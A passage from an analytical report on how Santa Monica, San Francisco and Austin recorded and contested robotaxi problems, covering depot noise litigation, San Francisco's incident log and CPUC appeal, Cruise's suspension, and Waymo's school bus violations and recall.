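The owner of the lots tried to join the case on Waymo's side, but a judge refused in June 2026, according to *Judge Denies Santa Monica Landlord a Spot in Waymo Litigation* (2026). On July 27 Judge Bradley Phillips granted the city a preliminary injunction that barred Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until trial. He found a reasonable probability that the city would win at trial, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). He also found that the order would hurt Waymo less than the noise hurt residents, because the company could still offer rides at night with cars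 charged during the day. He wrote that the evidence did not show Waymo's fixes had been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance," as quoted in Casuso's *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations* (2026).

Waymo appealed, saying the order might restrict its service during some of the most dangerous hours on the road. Phillips declined to pause his order in the meantime, according to *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026). The Court of Appeal temporarily paused it a week later, before the city had filed its response, as the City of Santa Monica pointed out in *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026). In September the appeals court extended the pause until it decides the appeal. Hall (2026), in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*, described this as overturning the injunction, but the order he quoted only suspends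 it. The appeals court has not ruled on whether the depots are a nuisance, and the trial is still to come.

The city therefore had quiet nights for about two and a half weeks. The smaller changes have lasted longer. Waymo had every reason to make the reversing beeps quieter under pressure from residents, the council and a possible lawsuit, so this is a fair example of the second grade, though the 90 percent figure is the company's own. An ordinary permit may yet help the neighbors more than the injunction. Voltera has applied for more curb cuts so that cars can enter and leave without driving the length of the alley, and the city has approved part of the work, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica*.

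Santa Monica also wrote the zoning rules it had lacked in 2023. By late July 2026 the council had voted 7–0 for an emergency ordinance that confines depots for driverless fleets to certain commercial areas, according to Santa Monica Next's *Council Briefs*. Within 100 feet of a residential zone, operators may not clean or service cars between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., but cars may still come and go to charge. An earlier draft would have effectively banned overnight charging, and the council may well have dropped that part because the state protects charging stations. The ordinance is awkward for the city's lawsuit because it permits at new depots much of what the city wants a court to stop on Broadway.

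Neighboring Culver City tried to act before it had any depots. Its staff had received several inquiries from operators and wanted to avoid the noise and light that had troubled Santa Monica. On August 10, 2026, its council considered a 45-day freeze on building permits for depots while staff wrote zoning rules, according to the City of Culver City's *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026* (2026). The freeze needed a four-fifths majority but received two votes in favor and one against, with one abstention and one recusal. The city therefore remained open to applications, and its code still had no rules for depots.

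## San Francisco's robotaxi log and its lawsuit, 2022–2025

San Francisco could set terms for Waymo at its airport, but it had little bargaining power on its own streets, where the California DMV and the CPUC had authority. The city could still record what the cars did and report it to both agencies, which it began doing in 2022. The CPUC voted against the city in August 2023, and the city lost in court in January 2025.

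### How the city built its log

San Francisco's robotaxi log began in late May 2022, when managers at the city's Department of Emergency Management noticed 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic lanes, according to SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023). Staff added reports from residents, city workers, news stories and social media. Muni, the city's transit system, reported a Cruise car that had driven into a coned-off construction zone before dawn. In one month, dispatchers sent crews to at least three robotaxis with "unresponsive" passengers who turned out to be asleep, according to Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis get the green light on 24/7 service in San Francisco*.

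Firefighters recorded their encounters with robotaxis on the department's "Unusual Occurrence" forms. By June 2023 they had filed so many that the department renamed the reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident," Mission Local (2023) reported.

In protests filed with the CPUC in January 2023, the city first counted 92 incidents between late May and December 2022. Four months later, SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise* (2023) listed 101 for June to December from Cruise cars alone. Staff had presumably found more reports or widened the definition of an incident. Cruise's monthly count tripled from 19 in January 2023 to 57 in April, while Waymo's rose from 5 to 30. At a CPUC conference on August 7, the city put the total at almost 600.

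The number of written reports from the fire department grew from 18 in the city's May filings to 55 by the August conference. They are the strongest part of the log, because a trained witness wrote each one soon after the event, often with a time and place. On May 9 a Waymo car stopped behind a fire truck that was backing into its station. The company's remote attendant told a firefighter that neither of them could move the car, so the truck drove around the block. On June 7 another car kept Engine 2 in its station for more than eight minutes. On August 5 a Waymo car parked between a fire engine and a burning car, and the crew had to walk around it with a charged hose.

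The other reports are harder to interpret. The city said they probably covered a small minority of all incidents, since most people who get stuck behind a stopped car don't call anyone. Part of the rise in 2023 could be due to people reporting more as the cars became news, and the cars were also driving more.

Of the 231 Cruise incidents with a recorded time in the city's figures, 62 percent happened between 7 p.m. and midnight and only 3 percent during the morning rush. SFMTA acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether the cars struggled in the dark or when carrying paying passengers, or whether they drove more at night.

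The log yields a rough rate for part of 2022. Cruise's cars drew 74 reports from June to November, when the company reported at most about 426,000 miles without a safety driver, so there was at least one report for about every 5,750 miles. Nobody outside the companies and their regulators could calculate a rate for the spring of 2023, when reports surged, because the DMV's published mileage ended in November 2022. There was also no comparable rate for human drivers, because no city logs every driver who double-parks.

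### What the companies had to report

State and federal rules required the companies to report some crashes and miles, but not the events that made up the city's log. *Joint Post Workshop Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2023) described these gaps as of June 2023. The third column below refers to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

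| Event | CPUC | California DMV | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Under permits for paid service, not pilot permits | Under test permits, not commercial ones | Yes |
| Miles driven | Yes | Yes, for testing | No |
| Passenger stop more than 18 inches from the curb | Under permits for paid service | No | No |
| Unplanned stop in traffic | No | No | No |
| Obstruction of a fire crew | No | No | No |

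Even the data that companies were required to report could be useless. For the quarter ending in February 2023, Cruise reported that its cars made no passenger stops more than 18 inches from the curb. The city found this hard to believe, since stopping in the traffic lane seemed to be the usual practice. Waymo redacted its figure.

San Francisco asked the CPUC to make robotaxi companies report every unplanned stop of at least 30 seconds that needed human help. The companies objected that this data would be expensive or impractical to collect. The city replied that 920 SFMTA transit vehicles already had a system that saved video whenever a driver braked hard or followed another vehicle too closely.

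At the August conference, Cruise disclosed 177 "vehicle retrieval events," in which it had to send someone to fetch a car, with an average response time of 14 minutes. Waymo disclosed 58, with an average of 10 minutes. The companies wrote the definition of a retrieval event themselves and didn't explain when they started measuring response time. The figures also left out cars that staff freed by remote control, some of which had blocked fire crews. Still, the city had repeatedly asked for this information without getting it, so the conference meets the first grade of effect.

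Police tickets might have produced a better record, and according to the Los Angeles Times (2023), the CPUC pointed out that cities could issue them. But cities could ticket driverless cars only for parking violations. Under California law, a citation for a moving violation is a type of arrest, and the driver is released after signing a promise to appear in court. A driverless car has no driver to sign, so until Assembly Bill 1777 took effect in 2026, police could not cite one for a moving violation such as running over a fire hose.

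### The protests and the August 2023 vote

Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides throughout the city, at any hour and with no limit on the number of cars. Cruise asked for a similar expansion of the paid service it already ran at night. Both used an "advice letter," a simplified procedure that has no evidentiary hearing and that the CPUC's rules reserve for requests it expects to be uncontroversial.

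Under a 2020 decision, a company needed a DMV permit and a passenger safety plan, and CPUC staff checked whether the plan was complete and reasonable. The decision did not require a particular level of performance on the road.

In its protests, San Francisco asked the CPUC to limit the area, hours and number of cars in paid service, require more data, and loosen the limits as performance improved, rather than reject paid service altogether. In May 2023, CPUC staff published draft approvals in which they shared many of the city's concerns about blocked traffic and transit but included none of the limits.

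The CPUC did respond to the log in other ways. On May 25 the commissioner in charge, Genevieve Shiroma, opened a process to write new reporting rules, citing the city's protests. She also helped convene the August 7 conference on fire and police operations, which at least four commissioners attended. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told them it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles." Waymo answered that it had trained more than 900 of the city's police officers and firefighters. In their conference slides, *CPUC Status Conference*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) countered that this training did not address the current problems and that the cars and remote staff needed better training instead.

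Three days later the commission approved both applications by three votes to one. Both companies could already give free driverless rides in the city at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares for Autonomous Vehicle* (2023), so the approvals mainly let them charge fares. But fares gave them a reason to grow. Cruise had 390 cars, and its chief executive had just told investors that San Francisco could absorb several thousand.

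Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, said, "These resolutions are before us because these carriers satisfy our rules." He had a point, because an applicant that meets the published conditions can reasonably expect a permit, and a regulator that adds conditions at the last minute makes its rules hard to rely on. But the CPUC had written the conditions before any driverless car carried passengers in San Francisco, and could modify a permit at any time. It could have approved paid service with a temporary cap on the number of cars, at little cost to either company.

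Shiroma, who voted no, disagreed with the majority's claim that the city's anecdotes were not strong enough evidence, and called the finding that the companies had a good safety record "short-sighted." The majority's objection to anecdotes was awkward because the CPUC had never required the companies to collect anything better. Commissioner Darcie Houck voted yes but asked staff to report in three months on options for limiting the number of cars.

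The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled on three streets in North Beach. Cruise blamed a lack of wireless bandwidth caused by a music festival more than four miles away. The city cited the episode in SFMTA's *San Francisco's Motion to Stay Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise* (2023), which asked the CPUC to pause the approval, and filed a matching motion for Waymo. It argued that a short pause would do the companies little harm because they could keep testing and running their existing services.

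On September 11 the city asked for a rehearing of both decisions. SFMTA's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023) contested Waymo's approval, arguing that the advice letter was the wrong procedure for a contested question, that the CPUC had neglected its duty to protect the public, and that state law required an environmental review. The approvals stayed in force, and the city challenged the Waymo decision in the California Court of Appeal.

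The city did not get its main request through the log. The log arguably had a modest result at the third grade, because Shiroma's work on reporting rules started partly from the city's protests.

### Cruise's fleet cut and suspension

The DMV acted against Cruise sooner than the CPUC did. On August 17, a week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck on an emergency call. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, with no more than 50 driverless cars on the road by day and 150 at night. Cruise agreed.

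The August collision clearly triggered the DMV's request for a smaller fleet, but the city's log probably helped. The city had been sending incident reports to the DMV for months, and the agency said it was looking into several recent incidents rather than one crash. An earlier crash also suggests that the accumulated record mattered. When a Cruise car ran into the back of a Muni bus in March, the company recalled the software in 300 cars, but the DMV did not ask for a smaller fleet. However, the August crash involved a fire truck and an injured passenger, which alone could explain the tougher response. The city deserves partial credit for a result at the third grade.

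It deserves much less credit for the October suspension. In the crash that led to it, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The agency said Cruise had not initially shown it the video of the dragging. The CPUC also suspended the company and accused it of covering up the details, according to Occupy SF's *'Stuck and Confused' Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout*.

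The DMV's two reasons for suspending Cruise's permits had little to do with blocked streets. The decisive evidence was the car's own video, which the city could not have collected. The city's years of complaints may have made state officials quicker to distrust Cruise, but a company that withholds such a video from its regulator would probably lose its permit anyway. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

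### What the appeals court decided

By oral argument in November 2024, the case concerned only Waymo. The city's lawyers told the judges that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). On January 14, 2025, the court ruled for the CPUC in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*.

The standard of review made the city's case very hard to win. The court gave the commission's findings a strong presumption of correctness, and would reverse only if no reasonable person could have reached the same conclusions. A law firm's summary, Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion in Issuing a Driverless AV Deployment*, describes how the judges then dealt with the city's arguments:

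- The city said the CPUC had considered only the safety of passengers and ignored everyone else on the street. The judges held that the CPUC could leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it. The commission had made that choice in its 2020 decision, which neither the city nor anyone else had challenged.
- The city said an advice letter was the wrong procedure for such a controversial permit. The judges held that the commission could choose its own procedures, and that the 2020 decision had provided for this one.
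- The city said the evidence did not support the finding that Waymo had a "good safety record." The judges found it sufficient, because Waymo's driverless cars had been in few incidents and most of those were minor.
- The city said that Waymo's traffic violations should have disqualified it. The judges replied that the CPUC denies permits only for "repeated or egregious violations," and that Waymo's were isolated.

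The last two answers showed weaknesses in the log. Many of the almost 600 incidents involved Cruise, whose record was no longer at issue. The log also contained reports rather than proven violations, partly because police could not cite driverless cars for how they drove. Sedona also had to prove violations by rental owners before they counted, but it could bring a case.

The city also tried to show that Waymo's cars injured people more often than human drivers did. The judges objected that the city's figure was an "extrapolated number" from limited data that did not account for factors such as rural driving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025).

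### Why the city's crash rate was fragile

The city calculated its rate from reports that Waymo and Cruise had filed with regulators. The method was simple:

injury rate = crashes with injuries ÷ miles driven × 100 million

NHTSA put the national average for 2021 at 80 injuries per 100 million miles. The last two rows of this table, which do not come from the city, show how many injuries that rate would predict over the same distance and the range of true rates consistent with so few crashes. The range is based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events.

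| June–November 2022 | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in the city's calculation | 1,922,825 | 789,976 |
| Crashes with injuries | 2 | 4 |
| City's rate per 100 million miles | 104 | 506 |
| Compared with the national average | 1.3 times | 6.3 times |
| Injuries predicted at the national rate | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 95 percent range for the true rate | 13 to 376 | 138 to 1,296 |

Waymo's rate is based on 2 crashes, compared with the 1.5 expected at the national average rate over the same mileage. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 52, well below the national average. With one more, it would have been 156, nearly double the average. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have two or more such crashes in about 45 percent of six-month periods with this mileage. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether Waymo was safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

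Cruise's figure is much harder to explain by chance, because a fleet with an average crash rate would have four or more injury crashes over that distance less than 1 percent of the time. The city's statistics would have deserved a more serious answer if its lawsuit had been about Cruise.

The mileage was also uncertain. Waymo reported 798,461 miles to the DMV and 1,124,364 to the CPUC, and the city added the two figures, although some miles may have been in both. If the CPUC total already included all the DMV miles, the rate was 178. The city noted that it had used the total most favorable to Waymo. The miles also included test drives with a person behind the wheel, so the rate did not measure driverless cars alone.

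The CPUC wrote in its draft that Waymo's *driverless* cars had been in no injury crashes in California. The city replied that Waymo had reported at least four injury crashes with its automated system engaged. Both statements could be true if a safety driver was in the car each time.

One of the four also looks like a mistake. Its federal report number, 30412-5101, appears in the city's filing about Cruise too, and the other numbers on the city's Waymo list start with a different prefix, so the crash was probably Cruise's. The error is unlikely to have affected the rate, since that report number is the highest on either list and probably belongs to a crash in 2023.

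The national average was a poor comparison for other reasons. It covers rural highways as well as city streets, and drivers on dense streets have many more chances per mile to hit someone, though often at lower speeds. The average is also based on crashes that police recorded, while companies had to report even minor injuries to NHTSA. Both differences make Waymo look worse than it was. But the city counted crashes while NHTSA counted injured people, which makes Waymo look better because one crash can injure several people.

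San Francisco's lawyers knew that the data were limited. SFMTA called the analysis preliminary and urged the CPUC to hire experts to extend it. In August 2023 the city argued that the companies had not driven enough miles to support any conclusion about their safety compared with human drivers. The argument was sound, but it also meant that the city's own figure could not support such a conclusion.

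The CPUC also relied on too little data. In its draft approval for Cruise, the commission said it was "encouraged" that the company's five collisions under its permit for paid service had caused no injuries. Cruise had driven only 87,283 miles under that permit, and at the national rate 0.07 injuries would be expected over that distance. A fleet ten times as dangerous as the average driver would still have had about an even chance of injuring nobody. The city was right that the commission had no good statistical basis for calling Cruise's record good.

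The judges had to decide only whether a reasonable person could call Waymo's record good, not whose statistics were better, so uncertainty favored the CPUC. To win on this point, the city needed evidence strong enough to rule out the CPUC's view, and two crashes did not meet that standard.

Later evidence has mostly supported Waymo on crashes. The R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, a commentary from a think tank that favors light regulation, quotes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The sample covered four cities and only the types of crashes that people typically report to police. Waymo has also told the CPUC that, by its own comparison, its cars have fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks.

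These figures don't address the fire department's complaint, because a car that traps a fire engine in its station for eight minutes doesn't count as a crash. The city had detailed evidence on obstruction and weak evidence on injuries, yet it let much of the argument over Waymo's "good safety record" focus on injuries. It might have done better to measure delay. The city runs its own 911 dispatch, so even without the companies' mileage it could compare arrival times on calls where a robotaxi got in the way with times on similar calls. But after stalled Waymo cars added to the confusion of a blackout in December 2025, SFMTA told the CPUC that the effect on emergency crews and transit was "difficult to measure."

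### Would a less deferential court have helped?

Seven months after San Francisco lost, the California Supreme Court reduced the deference that courts owe the CPUC. The case, *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com.* (2025), was about how much utilities must pay customers for electricity from rooftop solar panels. An appeals court had upheld the commission's reading of the law under a 1968 test that protected any interpretation bearing a "reasonable relation" to the statute's purpose and language. The Supreme Court held that the legislature had expanded judicial review of most commission decisions in the late 1990s, so the old test no longer applied to them and judges must use their own judgment about what the Public Utilities Code means.

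The new rule would help a city in a dispute about the law, and San Francisco had one such argument. The stated purpose of the state act on charter carriers, which covers robotaxi companies, is to promote "carrier and public safety." The city argued that this gave the CPUC a duty it could not leave to the DMV. A court would now have to decide for itself what the act requires. The city would have a better chance than in 2025, but it could still lose, because a statement of purpose does not clearly forbid one agency from relying on another's expertise.

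The ruling helps the city less with its other arguments. The Supreme Court's decision was about interpreting statutes, and whether Waymo had a good safety record is a question of fact. The choice of an advice letter depended largely on the CPUC's own rules, and judges have more reason to defer to the commission on those. A new suit would also face the objection that the city did not challenge the 2020 decision when the CPUC made it.

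The commission has kept using that decision. When Waymo expanded to parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula, San Francisco's county transportation authority, San Mateo County and Los Angeles's transportation department all asked for a review. In *Draft Resolution TL-19150*, CPUC staff proposed upholding the expansion because Waymo had submitted the required safety plan. In August 2026, staff approved another expansion and a new vehicle under the same decision, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). A city that wants to test the Supreme Court's ruling would therefore do better to challenge the next general rules as soon as the commission adopts them than to wait for a permit it dislikes.

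## Austin's incident dashboard and the school bus violations, 2023–2026

San Francisco could complain to two state agencies about robotaxis, but Austin had none to complain to until 2026, because the Texas law that took power over driverless cars away from cities also kept state agencies from regulating them.

That law, Senate Bill 2205 (*An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*), took effect in September 2017. It let a car drive itself on Texas highways, with or without a person inside, if the car could obey traffic law, carried a recording device, met federal standards, was registered and titled, and had ordinary liability insurance. Companies did not have to apply for permission or prove that their cars met these conditions. If a car broke a traffic law, the owner of its driving system counted as the operator.

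The bill passed 31–0 in the Senate and 137–1 in the House. According to the House Research Organization's *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017), General Motors and Waymo testified for it in committee and nobody testified against it. Some opponents thought even these conditions might hold back a new technology, and others wanted higher insurance limits. None of the recorded arguments concerned the cities' loss of power, and no city appears on the witness list.

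### The expectations document and the dashboard

Austin could still ask companies to cooperate. It set up a working group of police, fire and ambulance services in 2023. It also wrote what Rachel Castignoli, its consultant on driverless cars, called an "expectations document." She told the city's Mobility Commission in July 2025 that the document covers information sharing and training for city staff. Companies had also told the city how many cars they had, which no law required. This was a small effect of the first grade, information gained. Austin Monitor reported that Waymo had more than 100 cars in service, Tesla had about 20, and three other companies were testing several dozen between them.

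The city's main record is its public dashboard. Transportation staff compile it from 311 requests and reports by other city departments, and update it every Monday. The entries include collisions, near misses, blocked traffic, cars that ignored police directions and other safety concerns. The city warns that it doesn't validate the reports and that they may not capture every event. Unlike San Francisco's log, the dashboard leaves out incidents that people only posted on social media. Staff pass the reports on to the companies.

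The dashboard had 127 reports in July 2025, 230 in early March 2026 and 248 by the end of April. The first 127 took about two years and the next 121 took a little over nine months, so the monthly pace more than doubled. More driverless cars were on the road by then, and people may have become more willing to report them. Without data on miles driven, the city cannot tell how much of the increase came from worse driving, the same problem that weakened San Francisco's log.

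The dashboard is a poor guide to crashes. In 2024 the city recorded two collisions involving a self-driving car, while federal data showed just under two dozen in Austin, according to a tally by The Texas Tribune. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, NHTSA, but nobody has to report them to the city. Even the federal count is tiny compared with the 15,872 crashes of all kinds in Travis County that year, though a meaningful comparison would need to account for miles driven.

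The dashboard is more useful for problems that companies don't have to report to anyone. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told council members in April 2026 that the cars had struggled with people directing traffic since July 2023, and obeyed traffic lights more reliably than officers' hand signals. Even without a rate, a handful of reports from different officers is enough to show that the problem exists, and repeated reports show that it hasn't gone away.

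A log that depends on people reporting problems will miss whatever they don't notice or don't think to report. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses in Austin about three times every two weeks, and none of the bus drivers had told the school district.

### Cameras on the buses

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) runs the city's public schools and has its own police department. In 2024 the district had a contractor, BusPatrol, put cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The district wanted to catch human drivers, who had been illegally passing its buses 10,000 to 12,000 times a year. By January 2026 the figure was a little over 7,000.

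Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing and wait until it has finished. When a car seems to break this rule, the system sends the video to BusPatrol, whose staff discard clips that don't show an offense, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. District police review the rest. Under a city ordinance, the citation is mailed to the car's registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo owns its cars, so the lack of a driver didn't prevent citations as it had in San Francisco, where police couldn't cite robotaxis for how they drove.

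In September 2025, someone filmed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The video prompted Austin ISD to review its own footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found illegal passes by Waymo cars going back to the first week of classes in August.

By mid-November, Waymo's cars had illegally passed Austin school buses 19 times, or about 1.5 times a week. If human drivers' 7,000 passes a year are spread evenly over some 36 school weeks, Waymo accounted for roughly one in 130 of the total. Its Austin fleet had just over 100 cars in July. Robotaxis do drive more than private cars, and NHTSA's estimates of 2,000 Waymo cars and two million miles a week nationwide imply 1,000 miles a week for each. Even so, a fleet of that size, or one several times larger,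 was probably well below one in 130 of the cars on the road in a city of about a million people. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company was confident its safety performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers." Peña may have been thinking of collisions, since the Austin cases involved none, but these rough numbers suggest that Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers at obeying the law.

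### What went wrong in the software

Waymo explained the fault to NHTSA in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles," which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way.

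Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analyzing a rise in illegal passes. On October 30 the company decided on an urgent update, which it installed across the fleet between November 5 and November 17. The update stopped the cars from giving priority to clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

The filing also suggests that this fault was not the only cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from September 25 or later, but Austin ISD alone had recorded 19 passes by November 14. The district's count started in August, before Waymo widely installed the faulty release in mid-September. Some of the gap may come from citations that reached Waymo late or that the company couldn't classify. But Atlanta's schools traced their first Waymo violation to May 2025, three months before the faulty release existed.

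### The district's request and Waymo's refusal

On November 5 Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. On November 20 the district's lawyers replied with a list of 19 violations, five of which had occurred after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district asked for an answer the same day.

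Waymo refused, saying it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. The district had no power to enforce the request, and said only that it was weighing its legal remedies. The five new violations were also weaker evidence than the letter implied. All happened by November 14, while Waymo was still installing the update, so some or all of the cars may have been running the old software. Waymo had created this confusion by telling the district on November 5 that the fix was already in place.

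A violation on December 1 was much harder to excuse because the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo car passed, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, and the update had been complete for two weeks.

The district then offered its own buses for testing. In December Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot and ran tests for four hours with seven of the district's buses, which came from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, told Ekbatani that there were two or three more violations afterward. On December 19 a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child was getting ready to cross to a waiting bus.

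The next known failure had a human cause. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. It prompted a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A software update aimed at the August fault could not have prevented this mistake.

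### Did the violations stop?

| Period | Illegal passes recorded by Austin ISD | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 5, 2025 | 14 | None yet |
| November 5 to 14, 2025 | 5 | Waymo installing the update |
| November 15, 2025, to mid-January 2026 | 5 | Update complete |
| Mid-January to early March 2026 | 1 | Update complete, tests with district buses done |

The last number comes from comparing the district's count of 24 violations in mid-January with the 25 tickets it had issued by early March, so it could be off by one or two, but the decline is still clear. Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no school bus citations since March. Because Austin ISD has cameras on every bus, a lack of citations there would be decent evidence that the violations had stopped, though the claim comes from Waymo and the period includes summer vacation.

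On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether a recall had worked. Most of the violations it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In Austin's record, by contrast, 19 of the 25 came before. NHTSA's majority must therefore depend largely on other incidents, perhaps in other cities or among those that Waymo reported itself. Outsiders cannot check, because NHTSA marked the company's count and the total as confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the public summary counts only eight citations from the Austin district. Waymo may have mostly fixed the problem in Austin but not elsewhere, or NHTSA may be counting incidents that no police department would cite.

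### Why federal authorities acted

The Atlanta video, rather than anything from Austin, prompted the first federal investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation on October 17, cites a single media report. The agency reasoned that Waymo's cars had driven so many miles that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Austin ISD then supplied those incidents. On November 24, four days after the district's letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused service as the district requested, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. On December 3, NHTSA formally demanded every citation and school district complaint, video of each incident including the remote workers' part in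 it, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which was the exposure data the district lacked (NHTSA, 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*). Waymo faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to respond, with a maximum of about $139 million.

Waymo filed the recall on December 10. It covered 3,067 vehicles, but Waymo had finished installing the update three weeks earlier, so the recall did not change them. The filing was useful because it put the cause, the dates and the promised result on the federal record, which gave NHTSA specific claims to test in 2026.

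The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them, opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026. By then Austin ISD had confirmed 24 passes. The board made the school district a formal party to the investigation alongside Waymo. This gave the district a stronger position than any other preempted body described so far, because a party takes part in the investigation instead of only submitting complaints.

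The bus record went further than San Francisco's log of almost 600 incidents for several reasons. Federal law regulates vehicles and leaves driving to the states, so local police deal with a person who ignores a stop arm. When the same software repeatedly fails to stop for stop arms across a whole fleet, the behavior can be a defect, and NHTSA has power over defects. The district also had video and could show that each pass broke a specific Texas law, so nobody had to rely on a firefighter's memory or argue about whether a car had been in the way. Waymo paid every ticket on time, according to Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police. That made it hard for the company to say it didn't know about the violations or to dispute the videos.

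The cameras also measured violations the same way every week. Texas gave the district no right to Waymo's mileage data, but the number of buses and the school timetable barely change during a term, so a weekly count could show whether an update had worked. Counts of 311 calls couldn't show this because they rise and fall with news coverage.

Public opinion also helped. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad that Waymo did not want a reputation for risking schoolchildren's lives. The tickets alone cannot have mattered much to the company. Reuters reported that they were $300 each, according to Bot Mutiny, so 25 of them cost Waymo about $7,500.

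The December tests earned the district the second grade on the yardstick, because Waymo would hardly have run them in the district's parking lot otherwise. The district also deserves much of the credit for a result at the third grade, which is action by the authority that holds the power. It doesn't deserve all of it, because NHTSA was already investigating and Waymo had already chosen its fix before the district's letter. Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director at Waymo, said in Axios' *Texas Testbed* that the company catches problems well before anyone reports them. The recall filing partly supports this for the August fault, but the district's cameras were evidently a better check than the company's assurances on the violations that continued after the update.

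### The ambulance on Nueces Street

Austin's police and fire departments had no equivalent of the bus cameras. The problem they had reported since 2023 happened again on the night of March 1, 2026, after a gunman opened fire near a bar on West Sixth Street, killing three people and wounding 15. Dispatchers took the first 911 call at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route.

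A police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of reaching it. Emergency officials said the delay did not significantly affect patients or the wider response. The quick removal was some progress from 2023, when a Cruise employee kept Austin firefighters from moving a stopped car for 20 minutes. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a transportation safety nonprofit, told The Texas Tribune that the city had no system for officers to move such a car four years earlier. The training that the city and the companies arranged voluntarily seems to have helped, although Cruise and Waymo are different companies and may always have handled such calls differently.

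A second blockage took longer to clear. Firefighters had set up an ambulance corridor between Sixth and Seventh streets, and found four or five Waymo cars stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them. Fire and police crews tried for several minutes to wave the cars through. The cars stayed there through several traffic light cycles, until someone reached Waymo's remote staff.

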